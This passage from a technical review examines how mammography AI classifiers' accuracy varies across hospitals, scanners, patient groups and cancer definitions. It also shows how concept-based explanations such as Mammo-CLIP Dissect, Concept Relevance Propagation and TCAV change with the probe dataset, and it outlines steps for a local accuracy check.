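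The largest test of an in-house model comes from Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Two Deep Learning–based AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection*. They ran it and a commercial model on 129,434 BreastScreen Norway examinations from 2008 to 2018. Both had an AUC of 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers together. The researchers set two thresholds by the share of examinations each would flag, with these results for the in-house model:

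| Examinations flagged | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|
| 3.2% | 606 of 741 (82%) |
| 11.1% | 694 of 741 (94%) |

The looser threshold flags about 14,400 examinations, of which roughly one in 21 had a screen-detected cancer. Radiologists had found the 741 cancers in the table at screening. The model flagged only 44.7% of the interval cancers at this threshold, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news article *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads*.

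### Whether the two studies used the same classifier

The in-house model's AUC of 0.93 may not be the ResNet101's missing accuracy figure, although there are some grounds for linking the two. RSNA identifies the in-house model as the Norwegian Computing Center's and says it was trained on 600,000 BreastScreen Norway examinations that were separate from the test data. The Center's project page, *Trustworthy AI for breast cancer screenings (AIforScreening)*, presents the two-stage model of 2023 as a result of the same project that produced the ResNet101. Salahuddin and colleagues describe that two-stage model as a ResNet101, and its AUC of 0.931 is almost the same as the in-house model's.

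None of this establishes that they are the same classifier. The commercial program in the 2023 paper had an AUC of 0.918 and the one in the later evaluation had 0.93, so the two papers used different programs, different test images or both. The abstracts don't say whether the in-house model is the two-stage model, or whether the ResNet101 is one of its networks. AIforScreening ran from 2021 to 2025 and also studied changes in equipment and the use of earlier examinations, so it may well have produced several classifiers.

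Even if the ResNet101 were part of the evaluated model, the AUC of 0.93 would measure the whole system, while the neuron labels describe only one network. A single network's accuracy can differ from the system's. In the early design, the first network alone had an AUC of 0.913 for screening cancers, the second had 0.932, and averaging their scores gave 0.940.

The probe images are a bigger obstacle because they evidently didn't come from the Cancer Registry. The Norwegian researchers list applying the method to Registry data as future work. The images most likely came from VinDr-Mammo, the Vietnamese dataset in the study they were reproducing, though the abstract doesn't name the dataset. An AUC measured on Norwegian screening examinations can't show how well the classifier scored those images.

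The Center's work suggests how much a change of images can affect accuracy. Dahl and colleagues took a classifier that other researchers had trained on foreign mammograms with outlined lesions, and ran it on Norwegian examinations. Its AUC for screening cancers was 0.833. Retraining its final part on Norwegian data raised this to 0.861, still well below the 0.940 for the networks trained locally without outlines. A Norwegian classifier could lose accuracy on foreign images in the same way. When Dahl and colleagues published the two-stage model, they had tested it on images from several breast centres but only one manufacturer.

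### Four combinations of accuracy and labels

A classifier's labels may be mostly clinical or mostly non-clinical, whether or not the classifier is accurate on the probe images.

| Accuracy on the probe images | Neuron labels | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Clinical | The classifier works on these patients, and some of its features seem to correspond to radiological findings. Its scores may or may not depend on those features. |
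| Good | Non-clinical | The classifier works on these patients, but the labels don't explain how. It may use signs that the concept list doesn't cover, or a shortcut such as a marker on the image. |
| Poor | Clinical | The classifier may detect relevant findings but fails to turn them into correct scores. The labels would falsely reassure a clinician. |
| Poor | Non-clinical | The classifier fails on these patients, perhaps because the images differ from its training images. The labels may not describe how it works at the hospital where it was developed. |

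The Norwegian abstract reports that a larger share of labels were non-clinical for the ResNet101 than for Mammo-CLIP, but it doesn't give the ResNet101's share. If most of the ResNet101's labels were non-clinical, the classifier belongs in the second or the fourth row. For a hospital with patients like those in the probe dataset, the second row would mean a useful classifier to check for shortcuts, and the fourth would mean one it shouldn't use. The labels are the same in both rows, so only an accuracy check can show which row applies.

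A simple programming mistake could produce the case in the third row. Each network in the Center's early design has one output for cancer and one for no cancer, and the risk score is the first minus the second. Suppose such a network ranks single images with an AUC of 0.90, and a programmer accidentally swaps the two outputs. The AUC falls to 0.10 because every ranking is reversed. The neurons inside the network respond to the images exactly as before, so Mammo-CLIP Dissect gives them the same labels. A real fault would usually be less extreme, such as an output layer that gives too much weight to a feature that responds to harmless calcifications.

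### Low alignment in an accurate classifier

The second row is a real possibility for the ResNet101 because of how the Center trains its classifiers. In the early design, the networks learned only whether an image showed a breast with a screen-detected cancer, so training did not require separate features for masses or calcifications. A network could perform well with features that combine several findings or match no BI-RADS term. Mammo-CLIP Dissect would still label every neuron, using an everyday word if necessary.

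Some evidence suggests that a screening model can respond to signs radiologists don't name. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* looked at women whose cancers were detected by BreastScreen Norway, including their examinations two and four years earlier. An in-house model had given 47 of these women scores in the top 10% at both earlier examinations. Four years before diagnosis, its marking matched the site of the later cancer in at least one view in 57% of cases. Two radiologists who knew about the later cancers reviewed the images and classified 89% as negative or as showing only minimal, non-specific signs. The most frequent features at diagnosis, spiculated masses and densities with calcifications, were absent from the earlier images.

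If the model was responding to early changes in the tissue, a list of established radiological terms might not include a good name for them. The study can't show whether it was, because it included only women who later had cancer and had received high scores from the models, and some markings would match the cancer site by chance. The study also doesn't establish whether this in-house model is related to the ResNet101.

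The dissector could lower the alignment too. If the Norwegian researchers used Mammo-CLIP as the dissector, as Salahuddin and colleagues did for their classifiers, the comparison favoured Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder, whose agreement with the phrases is partly built in. Mammo-CLIP is also weak on calcifications, so as the dissector it could give a different label even to a ResNet101 neuron that responded perfectly to them.

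Some everyday labels may be left over from earlier training. Dahl and colleagues started their early networks from existing parameters and adapted them to greyscale, which suggests that the parameters were learned from colour photographs. If the ResNet101 began the same way, some of its neurons may still respond to the textures and shapes of everyday objects. That would do no harm as long as the output layer gave those neurons little weight.

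A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by leaving out the dissector and using the annotations in VinDr-Mammo. They could calculate how well each ResNet101 neuron's activation separates images with calcifications from images without them, choosing the best neuron on one half of the images and testing it on the other. A high AUC on the second half would show that the network has a feature for calcifications that the labels missed. A low AUC for every neuron would be harder to interpret, since several neurons together might still carry the information.

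### Concept Relevance Propagation

*Exploring Concept-Based Explainability in Breast Cancer Classification* (2024), an earlier 24-page research note from the Center, applies Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) and a companion method, Relevance Maximization (RelMax), to a mammography classifier. The approach needs neither a dissector nor a list of phrases.

CRP starts from the score for one image and works backward through the network. Suppose the score is 2.0, of which neuron A contributed 1.5 and neuron B 0.5. CRP divides A's 1.5 among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed to A, does the same for B, and continues down to the pixels. To find out what A responded to, a researcher traces only A's 1.5 back to the pixels, which produces a heatmap for that neuron. RelMax then collects the images in which A contributed most to the score. A person looks at these images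 and heatmaps, decides what they have in common, and names the concept.

Mammo-CLIP Dissect instead chooses a neuron's example images by how active the neuron is. A neuron that responds strongly to skin markers but hardly affects the score would have clear example images under either method, but CRP would also show that its contribution was small. CRP therefore comes closer to explaining a prediction. However, it calculates contributions using a rule for dividing up the score, and a researcher would have to change the neuron's activation and recalculate the score to confirm them. CRP also doesn't use the patients' outcomes, so it can't measure the model's accuracy.

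The Norwegian researchers compared subclasses of cancer. Most of the classifier's highly relevant concepts were common to the subclasses, but a few were exclusive to one of the selected subclasses. These patterns seemed to fit the researchers' intuitive idea of what each subclass should look like, and they agreed with information that radiologists had recorded about the cases. This is mainly evidence that the patterns are plausible, although the radiologists' records give them some independent support.

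The researchers believe the results could increase radiologists' trust in the classifier by showing them what it had learned, but the abstract reports no measurement of trust. The researchers also intended the method for quality assurance. For that purpose, the concepts shared by all subclasses deserve at least as much attention as the exclusive concepts, because the shared concepts made up most of the high-relevance ones and would probably include any shortcut that helped the classifier recognise cancer images in general.

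## Measuring accuracy on the probe dataset

Obtaining the figure missing from the Norwegian study would require running the ResNet101 on the probe images and comparing its scores with confirmed diagnoses. An AUC measured on a different dataset can't replace that figure, because mammography classifiers often lose accuracy on images from another hospital or scanner, and sometimes when the same scanner gets new software.

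### Accuracy at other hospitals

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification*, tested six classifiers on four mammogram datasets. Three of the classifiers were published models with high reported performance. All six were trained on a public film collection, the Digital Database for Screening Mammography, either alone or combined with other images, and did well on validation images from the same source. *BreastNet18*, a later classifier paper that summarises the results, reports AUCs between 0.44 (slightly worse than chance) and 0.65 on three datasets not used in training.

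*Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* reports similar losses for four other systems, whose AUCs were 0.26 to 0.36 lower on new images than in their developers' papers. Performance can also drop on a different selection of images from the same dataset. In the replication study *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography*, models that had scored about 0.85 on a selected part of CBIS-DDSM scored about 0.7 on the complete set.

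Models can lose accuracy at a new site even when small training sets and old film are not the cause, as Hsu, Hippe and colleagues (2022) found in *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation*. They tested an ensemble of the 11 best models from an international competition. The models were trained on a set of 144,231 examinations in Washington State, and the ensemble's AUC was 0.90 there and 0.92 in Sweden. On 37,317 examinations from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), it was 0.85, although the mammography equipment was similar at all three places. At a threshold that matched the radiologists' specificity of 93%, the ensemble caught 55% of the cancers there and the radiologists caught 83%.

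Hsu and colleagues suspect underspecification, in which models that learned different things can do equally well on test images from the hospital where they were trained. Some models may have learned the signs of cancer and others something that merely accompanies cancer at that hospital, so accuracy on those images doesn't show which of the two a model learned.

Newer systems have done better. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on 115,973 examinations from five British screening services. Its AUC was 0.978 for cancers that radiologists had found at the same screening. In 2023 and 2024, they connected the system to two of the services without showing its output to the radiologists. It ranked the new examinations as well as the old ones, with a per-breast AUC of 0.98 in both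 periods. But they had set its thresholds on images from about 2016, and at these thresholds it flagged 11.3% of the women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3% respectively.

After two weeks, the researchers chose stricter thresholds, aiming for a rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The first service's rate fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the reader, which just meets the target. The second service's rate stayed at 10%, against 4.7% for the reader. A hospital that had checked only the AUC would not have noticed these differences.

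### Scanners and image processing

Kelly and colleagues attribute part of the shift to a change of mammography machine. In their older data, the AI system flagged 6.3% of examinations from one Hologic model and 10.9% of those from its successor.

Manufacturers differ in how their scanners process the detector's raw readings into an image. Of the four manufacturers compared in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), Hologic's images emphasised sharp features most and Siemens's emphasised soft ones. Radiologists adjust to this easily, but a network that learned what calcifications look like from one manufacturer's images may respond differently to another's.

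Sharma, Ng and colleagues nevertheless concluded, from 275,900 mammograms, that AI could work as an independent reader across programmes and equipment. The paper's corresponding author works for Kheiron, which sells such software. Kheiron's program performed less well in north-east Scotland, on a Hologic scanner model on which nobody had tested it before. Its AUC was 0.95, but at the vendor's threshold it flagged 47.7% of 55,916 examinations, in a service that recalled 5.0%. A software upgrade to the scanners partway through roughly tripled the share it flagged, though the program itself had not changed. With separate thresholds for the periods before and after the upgrade, it flagged 13.0% of examinations and caught 277 of 303 screen-detected cancers.

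New thresholds don't always solve the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme that used three scanner models. They first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity overall, which was 23 on a scale to 100. They then chose a separate threshold for each scanner in the same way.

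| Scanner | Cancers | Flagged at 23 | Specificity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Specificity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 67 (90.5%) | 76.9% | 37 | 65 (87.8%) | 87.6% |
| Philips | 35 | 23 (65.7%) | 95.4% | 16 | 27 (77.1%) | 92.0% |
| GE | 21 | 19 (90.5%) | 77.6% | 30 | 19 (90.5%) | 83.1% |

Sensitivity at the common threshold averaged 83.8% across the three scanners, but the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips scanner. It gave screen-detected cancers a median score of 28 on Philips images and about 75 on the others. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 detected four more cancers and raised sensitivity there to 77.1%, but the program still missed eight, whereas the radiologists' double reading had missed two. The true figures may be a little worse, because Blum and colleagues chose each threshold on the same examinations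 they used to measure its performance. With only 35 cancers, the 95% interval for the 77.1% sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%.

The program's licence covers all three scanners. According to the vendor, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that too few came from Philips machines, but they couldn't verify this because the vendor hasn't published a detailed account of the training data.

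Philips images are not harder for every AI system. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three systems on Swedish examinations, and all three performed better on Philips images than on GE ones. Thresholds set on GE images didn't transfer to Philips images either. The false positive rate rose by 63% for one system and by more than 400% for the other two. Accuracy therefore depends on the combination of program and scanner, and knowing only one of them is not enough to predict it.

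### Patients and the definition of cancer

Accuracy depends on the patients, even when the scanners are identical. All three of Schurz and colleagues' systems performed better in women over 70 than in women in their forties, and worst in extremely dense breasts. Accuracy also varies with the kind of finding. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, which examined classifiers of small image patches, found that architectural distortion raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjustment for density, race and age. A hospital with younger patients, or with more cancers that appear as architectural distortion, can expect lower sensitivity from the same classifier.

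A dataset can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. When Schurz and colleagues built a dataset in which the images of cancers came from Philips scanners and those of healthy women from GE scanners, the AUCs of all three systems rose. The AUCs also rose when the cancer images came from early years and the healthy images from later years, mainly because the hospitals had changed their scanners and software in between. Public collections often combine several sources, so anyone who uses one to check accuracy should make sure that cancers and controls come from the same machines and years.

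The definition of a cancer case can change the result more than any of this. Using the same screening examinations, Kelly and colleagues report a sensitivity for Google's system of 91.3% when they count only the cancers that radiologists found at that screening, and 54.1% when they count every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the system flagged | Approximate number flagged |
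|---|---|---|---|
| At the same screening | 876 | 91.3% | 800 |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% | 84 |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% | 198 |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% | 1,082 |

Some of the later cancers were probably invisible, or did not yet exist, on the first mammogram, so nobody could expect a system to flag them all. But leaving them out favours the radiologists, because every cancer that remains is one they caught. Schurz and colleagues measured this effect for double reading. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up, 73% with two, 54% with three and 33% with four, although their decisions were the same throughout. The AI systems looked worse than the radiologists at one year and about equal to them at three.

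### Explanations from images on which the model fails

Suppose someone had named the neurons of the Swiss program using only the Philips images. The names would describe what its neurons respond to in images on which it missed a third of the cancers at the common threshold. They might be correct for those images and still mislead a radiologist who works with a Siemens scanner, where the program caught nine cancers in ten. (The names themselves can also change with the images, which is a separate problem.)

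The kind of failure the check finds affects how useful an explanation still is. In the British deployment, the system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts, and only the threshold was wrong. Its internal features may have worked as before, so an account of them could still be valid, although any statement about which women it flags would be out of date. When the AUC itself falls to 0.55, the system ranks cancers above healthy breasts only slightly more often than chance, so an explanation of a high score on those images is explaining something close to a guess.

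Good accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because accuracy is measured without using the explanation. Randomly shuffling the names of all the neurons would leave the sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged.

*Saliency of breast lesions* measured how much the area highlighted by each of four systems overlapped with the lesion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most accurate system, End2End, had an AUC of about 0.69 but the lowest overlap, 0.04. The system with the highest overlap, 0.38, had an AUC of 0.57. A radiologist who chose among the four by looking at the highlighted areas would probably have picked a less accurate one.

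A system can also flag an examination correctly because of the wrong part of the image. Google's system marked the correct breast in 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged in advance, and the precise lesion in 58.1%. About one in eight of these examinations therefore counted as a success even though the system had marked the healthy breast. This is a reason to measure accuracy by breast or by lesion where the records allow it, as Kelly and colleagues recommend.

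### What VinDr-Mammo's labels can measure

Salahuddin and colleagues used VinDr-Mammo as their probe dataset, and the Norwegian researchers probably did too. It doesn't allow a full accuracy check because it has no biopsy results. Its images come from two hospitals in Hanoi. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and a third settled their disagreements. They gave every breast a density grade and a BI-RADS category, and drew boxes around findings in categories 3, 4 and 5.

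These labels record what experienced readers thought, so nobody can calculate a classifier's sensitivity for cancer from them. A hundred breasts in category 4 might contain 3 cancers or 94. If all the readers missed a cancer, the breast is labeled normal, and a classifier that flags it is marked as giving a false positive.

Readers also disagree. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection*, a review, lists the resulting inconsistency in BI-RADS labels among the main problems of mammography datasets. The second and third readings in VinDr-Mammo reduce this inconsistency, but the labels are still opinions rather than diagnoses. The concept labels are also incomplete because the radiologists left benign findings unmarked, so an image without a calcification box may still show harmless calcifications.

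Published results don't always make clear what the labels are based on. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report that *Mammo-FM*, a newer and larger model of the same type as Mammo-CLIP, reaches an AUC of 0.83 for "cancer" on VinDr-Mammo without any training for the task, and 0.93 after training. The dataset has no biopsy results, so "cancer" presumably means a suspicious BI-RADS category.

The dataset works well for other questions. *Beyond Cancer Detection* used 500 of the dataset's cases to test a model's density predictions against the radiologists' consensus. That consensus is an adequate reference because density grades are a reader's judgement in ordinary practice too. It is also adequate for testing whether a classifier flags what radiologists would have called suspicious.

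Anyone who wants both an explanation and an accuracy figure from the same images should therefore choose a probe dataset with known outcomes. Kelly and colleagues used examinations from British screening services, drawn from the OPTIMAM image database, and could follow the women for 39 months. A hospital could do the same with its own archive and a cancer registry, and then produce the explanation from those images.

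### The check, step by step

1. Write down what the check is testing: the version of the model, the threshold in use, and whether a score belongs to a view, a breast or an examination. Decide in advance what shortfall against human readers would be acceptable, as *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a British pilot, recommends.
2. Establish the outcomes. A cancer needs a biopsy result, and a cancer-free examination needs a later negative screening or enough follow-up. State the length of the follow-up next to every sensitivity.
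3. Run the model on every probe image and count those it can't process. In the Swiss study there were 485 such examinations, besides 4,256 from a site whose scanner was incompatible for most of the period. Google's system doesn't accept women with breast implants, so its accuracy figures don't cover them.
4. Calculate the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, and the AUC, each with a 95% confidence interval.
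5. Check the calibration by grouping examinations with similar scores and comparing the average score in each group with the share that had cancer. The ensemble at UCLA overestimated the risk at every level. If a product's score isn't meant as a probability, the comparison still tells radiologists what a score of 40 means in their own patients.
6. Repeat the calculations by breast density, type of finding, and scanner model and software version.

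In a hypothetical example of step 4, the probe dataset contains 42 confirmed cancers and the classifier flags 38. Its sensitivity is 38/42, or 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 78% to 96%. A sample of 42 cancers is too small to tell whether the classifier misses about one cancer in 25 or more than one in five.

The subgroups in step 6 make this worse. If 12 of the 42 cancers were in dense breasts and the classifier flagged 9 of those, its sensitivity would be 75%, with an interval from 47% to 91%. It would have flagged 29 of the 30 cancers in other breasts. A radiologist should know about this difference, which might be real but could also be due to chance.

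Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring a subgroup's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, although at the rate of screen-detected cancers in their own data, 150 would take nearly 20,000. The estimate also assumes a sensitivity near 90%. At 60%, the same precision would require about 370 cancers. Few hospitals have that many for each density grade and scanner, so most local checks can detect very low sensitivity in a subgroup but not a modest shortfall.

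Small subgroups are still worth checking, because a model can perform well overall and fail badly in one of them. Hsu and colleagues at UCLA also tested a version of the ensemble that received the radiologist's assessment as an extra input. It performed about as well as the radiologists overall, but among women who had already had breast cancer, it caught 60% of the cancers, while the radiologists caught 85%.

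Most probe datasets contain far more cancers than a screening population does, since otherwise a researcher would need tens of thousands of images to get a few hundred. This distorts the positive predictive value. Take a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, used on a balanced dataset and at the cancer rate seen at UCLA:

| | Half the women have cancer | 0.6% of the women have cancer |
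|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cancers | 5,000 | 60 |
| Cancers flagged | 4,500 | 54 |
| Healthy women flagged | 500 | 994 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 5% |

Researchers can correct for an enriched sample if they know how they drew it. Hsu and colleagues used 78% of the cancers that the radiologists had caught but only 30% of the examinations correctly read as normal. They counted each caught cancer as 1.3 examinations and each correctly read normal examination as 3.4, which brought the cancer rate from 1.5% in the sample back to 0.6%. Calibration needs the same weights unless the sample already mirrors the screening population. Without them, the average score can't be compared with the risk of the women who come for screening.

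### What trials measure

The check evaluates the classifier alone, but in practice a radiologist sees its output and may follow it, ignore it or be misled by it. Kelly and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Google's system had replaced the second reader. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by at least 17.7%, but the number of disputed cases requiring a further reading rose by 60%. The radiologists in these records had never seen the system's output, so Kelly and colleagues had to assume that using the system would not have changed how they read the images.

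*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's working screening programme, 260,739 of whom were screened with AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the analysis didn't fully adjust for.

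The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to two groups. It was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software sorted examinations by risk, sending those with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. Schurz and colleagues summarise the early results, in which radiologists found more cancers among the about 40,000 women in the AI group than in the group with standard double reading, with a similar false positive rate and 44% less reading.

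These figures depend on what the radiologists did with the software's advice, so an analysis of stored images could not have produced them. They measure the combined effect of sorting, reading and decision support, without separating the contribution of each. A higher detection rate also doesn't by itself show that the women benefited, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group would be stronger evidence of benefit, but researchers can count those only by following both groups after the screening.

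## How the explanation changes with the probe dataset

A concept-based explanation can change with the probe dataset even if the classifier and the explanation method stay the same. Most measurements of this effect come from classifiers of photographs and skin lesions. For mammography, the main evidence is an appendix to *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, where changing both the dissector and the probe images reverses the paper's main result.

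### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Much of this research uses concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The vector for calcifications, for example, is the direction in which a linear classifier separates one layer's activations for images with calcifications from its activations for control images. The control images are usually chosen at random.

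For an image x, let f(x) be the activations in the chosen layer, and let h be the function by which the rest of the network turns them into the score for a class. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation. S(x) is therefore the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images in which this change is an increase:

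TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If moving toward "calcification" raises the malignancy score in 150 of 200 malignant images, the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so an image whose malignancy score barely rises contributes as much as one whose score rises sharply. The TCAV score also doesn't depend on whether the network classified the 200 images correctly.

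Any set of images yields a vector, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different control images, and accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test rejects vectors that reflect nothing in particular, but it can miss a vector that consistently reflects something other than the intended concept. In one of their examples, they used a vector for the concept "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the pictures of CEOs.

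### One scene classifier and two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same network with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets include labels for objects and their parts. The network assigns a photograph to one of 365 kinds of scene.

Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of the concept labels to the network's predictions. For a hockey arena, the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the researchers used ADE20k, and plaything and road when they used Pascal. The Pascal explanation of a cornfield included "dog".

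An older method, NetDissect, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names with the two datasets. Neuron 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The name from one dataset usually scored below the method's cut-off on the other, which suggests that most of these neurons were not simply responding to both things.

For TCAV, they compared each of 32 concepts' vectors from ADE20k with its vector from Pascal, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was only about 0.08 (the paper gives 0.078 in one place and 0.087 in another). Yet the vectors separated images with the concept from images without it quite well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, so someone who used and checked only one dataset would have found nothing wrong.

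Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from what the datasets contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Some of the disagreement between vectors may also be noise, since two vectors trained on different halves of one dataset would not match perfectly either. The paper's main text doesn't report that comparison, so 0.08 may overstate the effect of changing the dataset.

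### A worked example with calcifications and dense tissue

An invented network shows how the choice of images can reverse a conclusion. One of its layers has two neurons. The calcification neuron has the value 1 if the image shows calcifications and 0 if it doesn't, and the density neuron does the same for dense tissue. The malignancy score is three times the density neuron minus the calcification neuron, so calcifications lower the score. (A network might learn this if most of the calcifications in its training images were benign.)

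A researcher takes ten images with calcifications and ten without, and subtracts the second group's average activations from the first group's. This common shortcut for finding the vector is called difference of means. The first number in each vector below is for calcifications and the second is for density.

| Probe dataset | Dense, with calcifications | Dense, without calcifications | Vector | Change in score along the vector | TCAV |
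|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | (1, 1) | −1 + 3 = 2 | 1 |
| Often together | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | (1, 0.4) | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 1 |
| Balanced | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

In the dataset where calcifications and dense tissue always occur together, the vector points toward both, and the TCAV score of 1 wrongly suggests that calcifications raise the network's malignancy score in every malignant image. In the balanced dataset, the vector points toward calcifications alone, and the TCAV score of 0 correctly shows that they lower the malignancy score. The network and its malignancy scores for these images are the same in both cases, so its accuracy is also the same.

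The overlap doesn't have to be complete to reverse the conclusion. With this network, the conclusion reverses once the share of dense breasts differs between the two groups by more than a third. In the "often together" dataset, a linear classifier would rely less on density than difference of means does, but it couldn't tell the two concepts apart where they always coincide.

Testing the vector on other images might not expose the problem. The vector (1, 1) perfectly separates the images it came from, and its AUC for calcifications on the balanced dataset would still be 0.875.

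The names given to neurons also depend on the probe dataset. If calcifications and dense tissue always occur together, the images that most activate the density neuron all show calcifications, so Mammo-CLIP Dissect could label it "calcification". In the balanced dataset, half of those images have no calcifications, and the label would fit much worse. Jaheen found this kind of overlap in a real collection, CBIS-DDSM, where calcifications made up a larger share of the lesions in dense breasts than in non-dense breasts.

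### Related concepts, layers and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied such effects with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Because they generate the images, they can choose which properties occur together and which define a class.

Two concepts are entangled when the vector for one also responds to the other. In one version of the Elements dataset, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red, and in a third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red. The more often red and triangles appeared together in the training images, the more similar the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became.

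This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. When only triangles could be red, "red" received a high score for the class. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network relied on red. It could still have given red a little weight without making a mistake. The overlap between red and triangles was already in the network's training images, so balancing the probe images alone might not remove it.

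Concepts that exclude each other are linked too. The vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also meant "not blue" and "not green". Density grades also exclude each other, so a vector for "extremely dense" would probably also mean "not fatty".

The researcher's choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of images. For the shape "cross" and one class in Elements, the TCAV score suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the linear classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only under conditions that a real network is unlikely to meet. Vectors from different layers probably capture different aspects of a concept.

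They measured how often this matters by calculating an agreement score for each pair of concept and class. The score is 1 if all layers show the same direction of influence and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, so layers usually agree. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% of the pairs in the photograph network scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite direction from the rest.

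A vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the probe images. When all the examples of stripes were on the left, the vector represented "stripes on the left". Mammograms are prone to this problem because some structures usually appear in the same place. Lymph nodes, for instance, mostly appear near the armpit in the MLO view, so a vector for "lymph node" may partly represent that corner of the image.

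### Convincing scores from the wrong vectors

Nicolson and colleagues then tried concept vectors on a medical task, recognising melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. The network they trained reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images. They tested 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts (dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture). For each concept they used 70 example images and made 30 vectors with different control images.

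With random lesions as controls, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were right only 50% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then switched to controls that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, because of this low accuracy. The switch raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, still below the 80% to 90% for the shortcuts.

The TCAV scores looked convincing with either set of controls. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers. The concept vectors themselves looked less convincing. With the "absent" controls, the vector for regular vascular structures had a positive cosine similarity (0.11) with only one other vector, the one for its opposite, irregular vascular structures.

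Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the two vectors were alike because they used the same controls. If so, both would point from "no vascular structures" toward "vascular structures" and carry little information about whether the structures were regular. They concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores. The TCAV explanation was plausible, and a clinician who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt it.

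The same thing could easily happen with masses. If a researcher makes vectors for "spiculated mass" and "circumscribed mass" using mammograms without a mass as the controls for both, each vector may mostly represent "mass". To avoid this, Kim and colleagues describe the relative concept activation vector, which the researcher makes by training the linear classifier to separate the two concepts from each other. In this example, circumscribed masses would be the controls for spiculated ones.

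The ruler concept appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another. The linear classifiers in the two layers were almost equally accurate, so Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the network used rulers as a shortcut.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

The probe dataset also limits which concepts an explanation can contain, because most methods need labelled examples of each concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether networks can learn these concepts. If a network recognises bedrooms more reliably than beds, it probably doesn't recognise a bedroom by first finding the bed.

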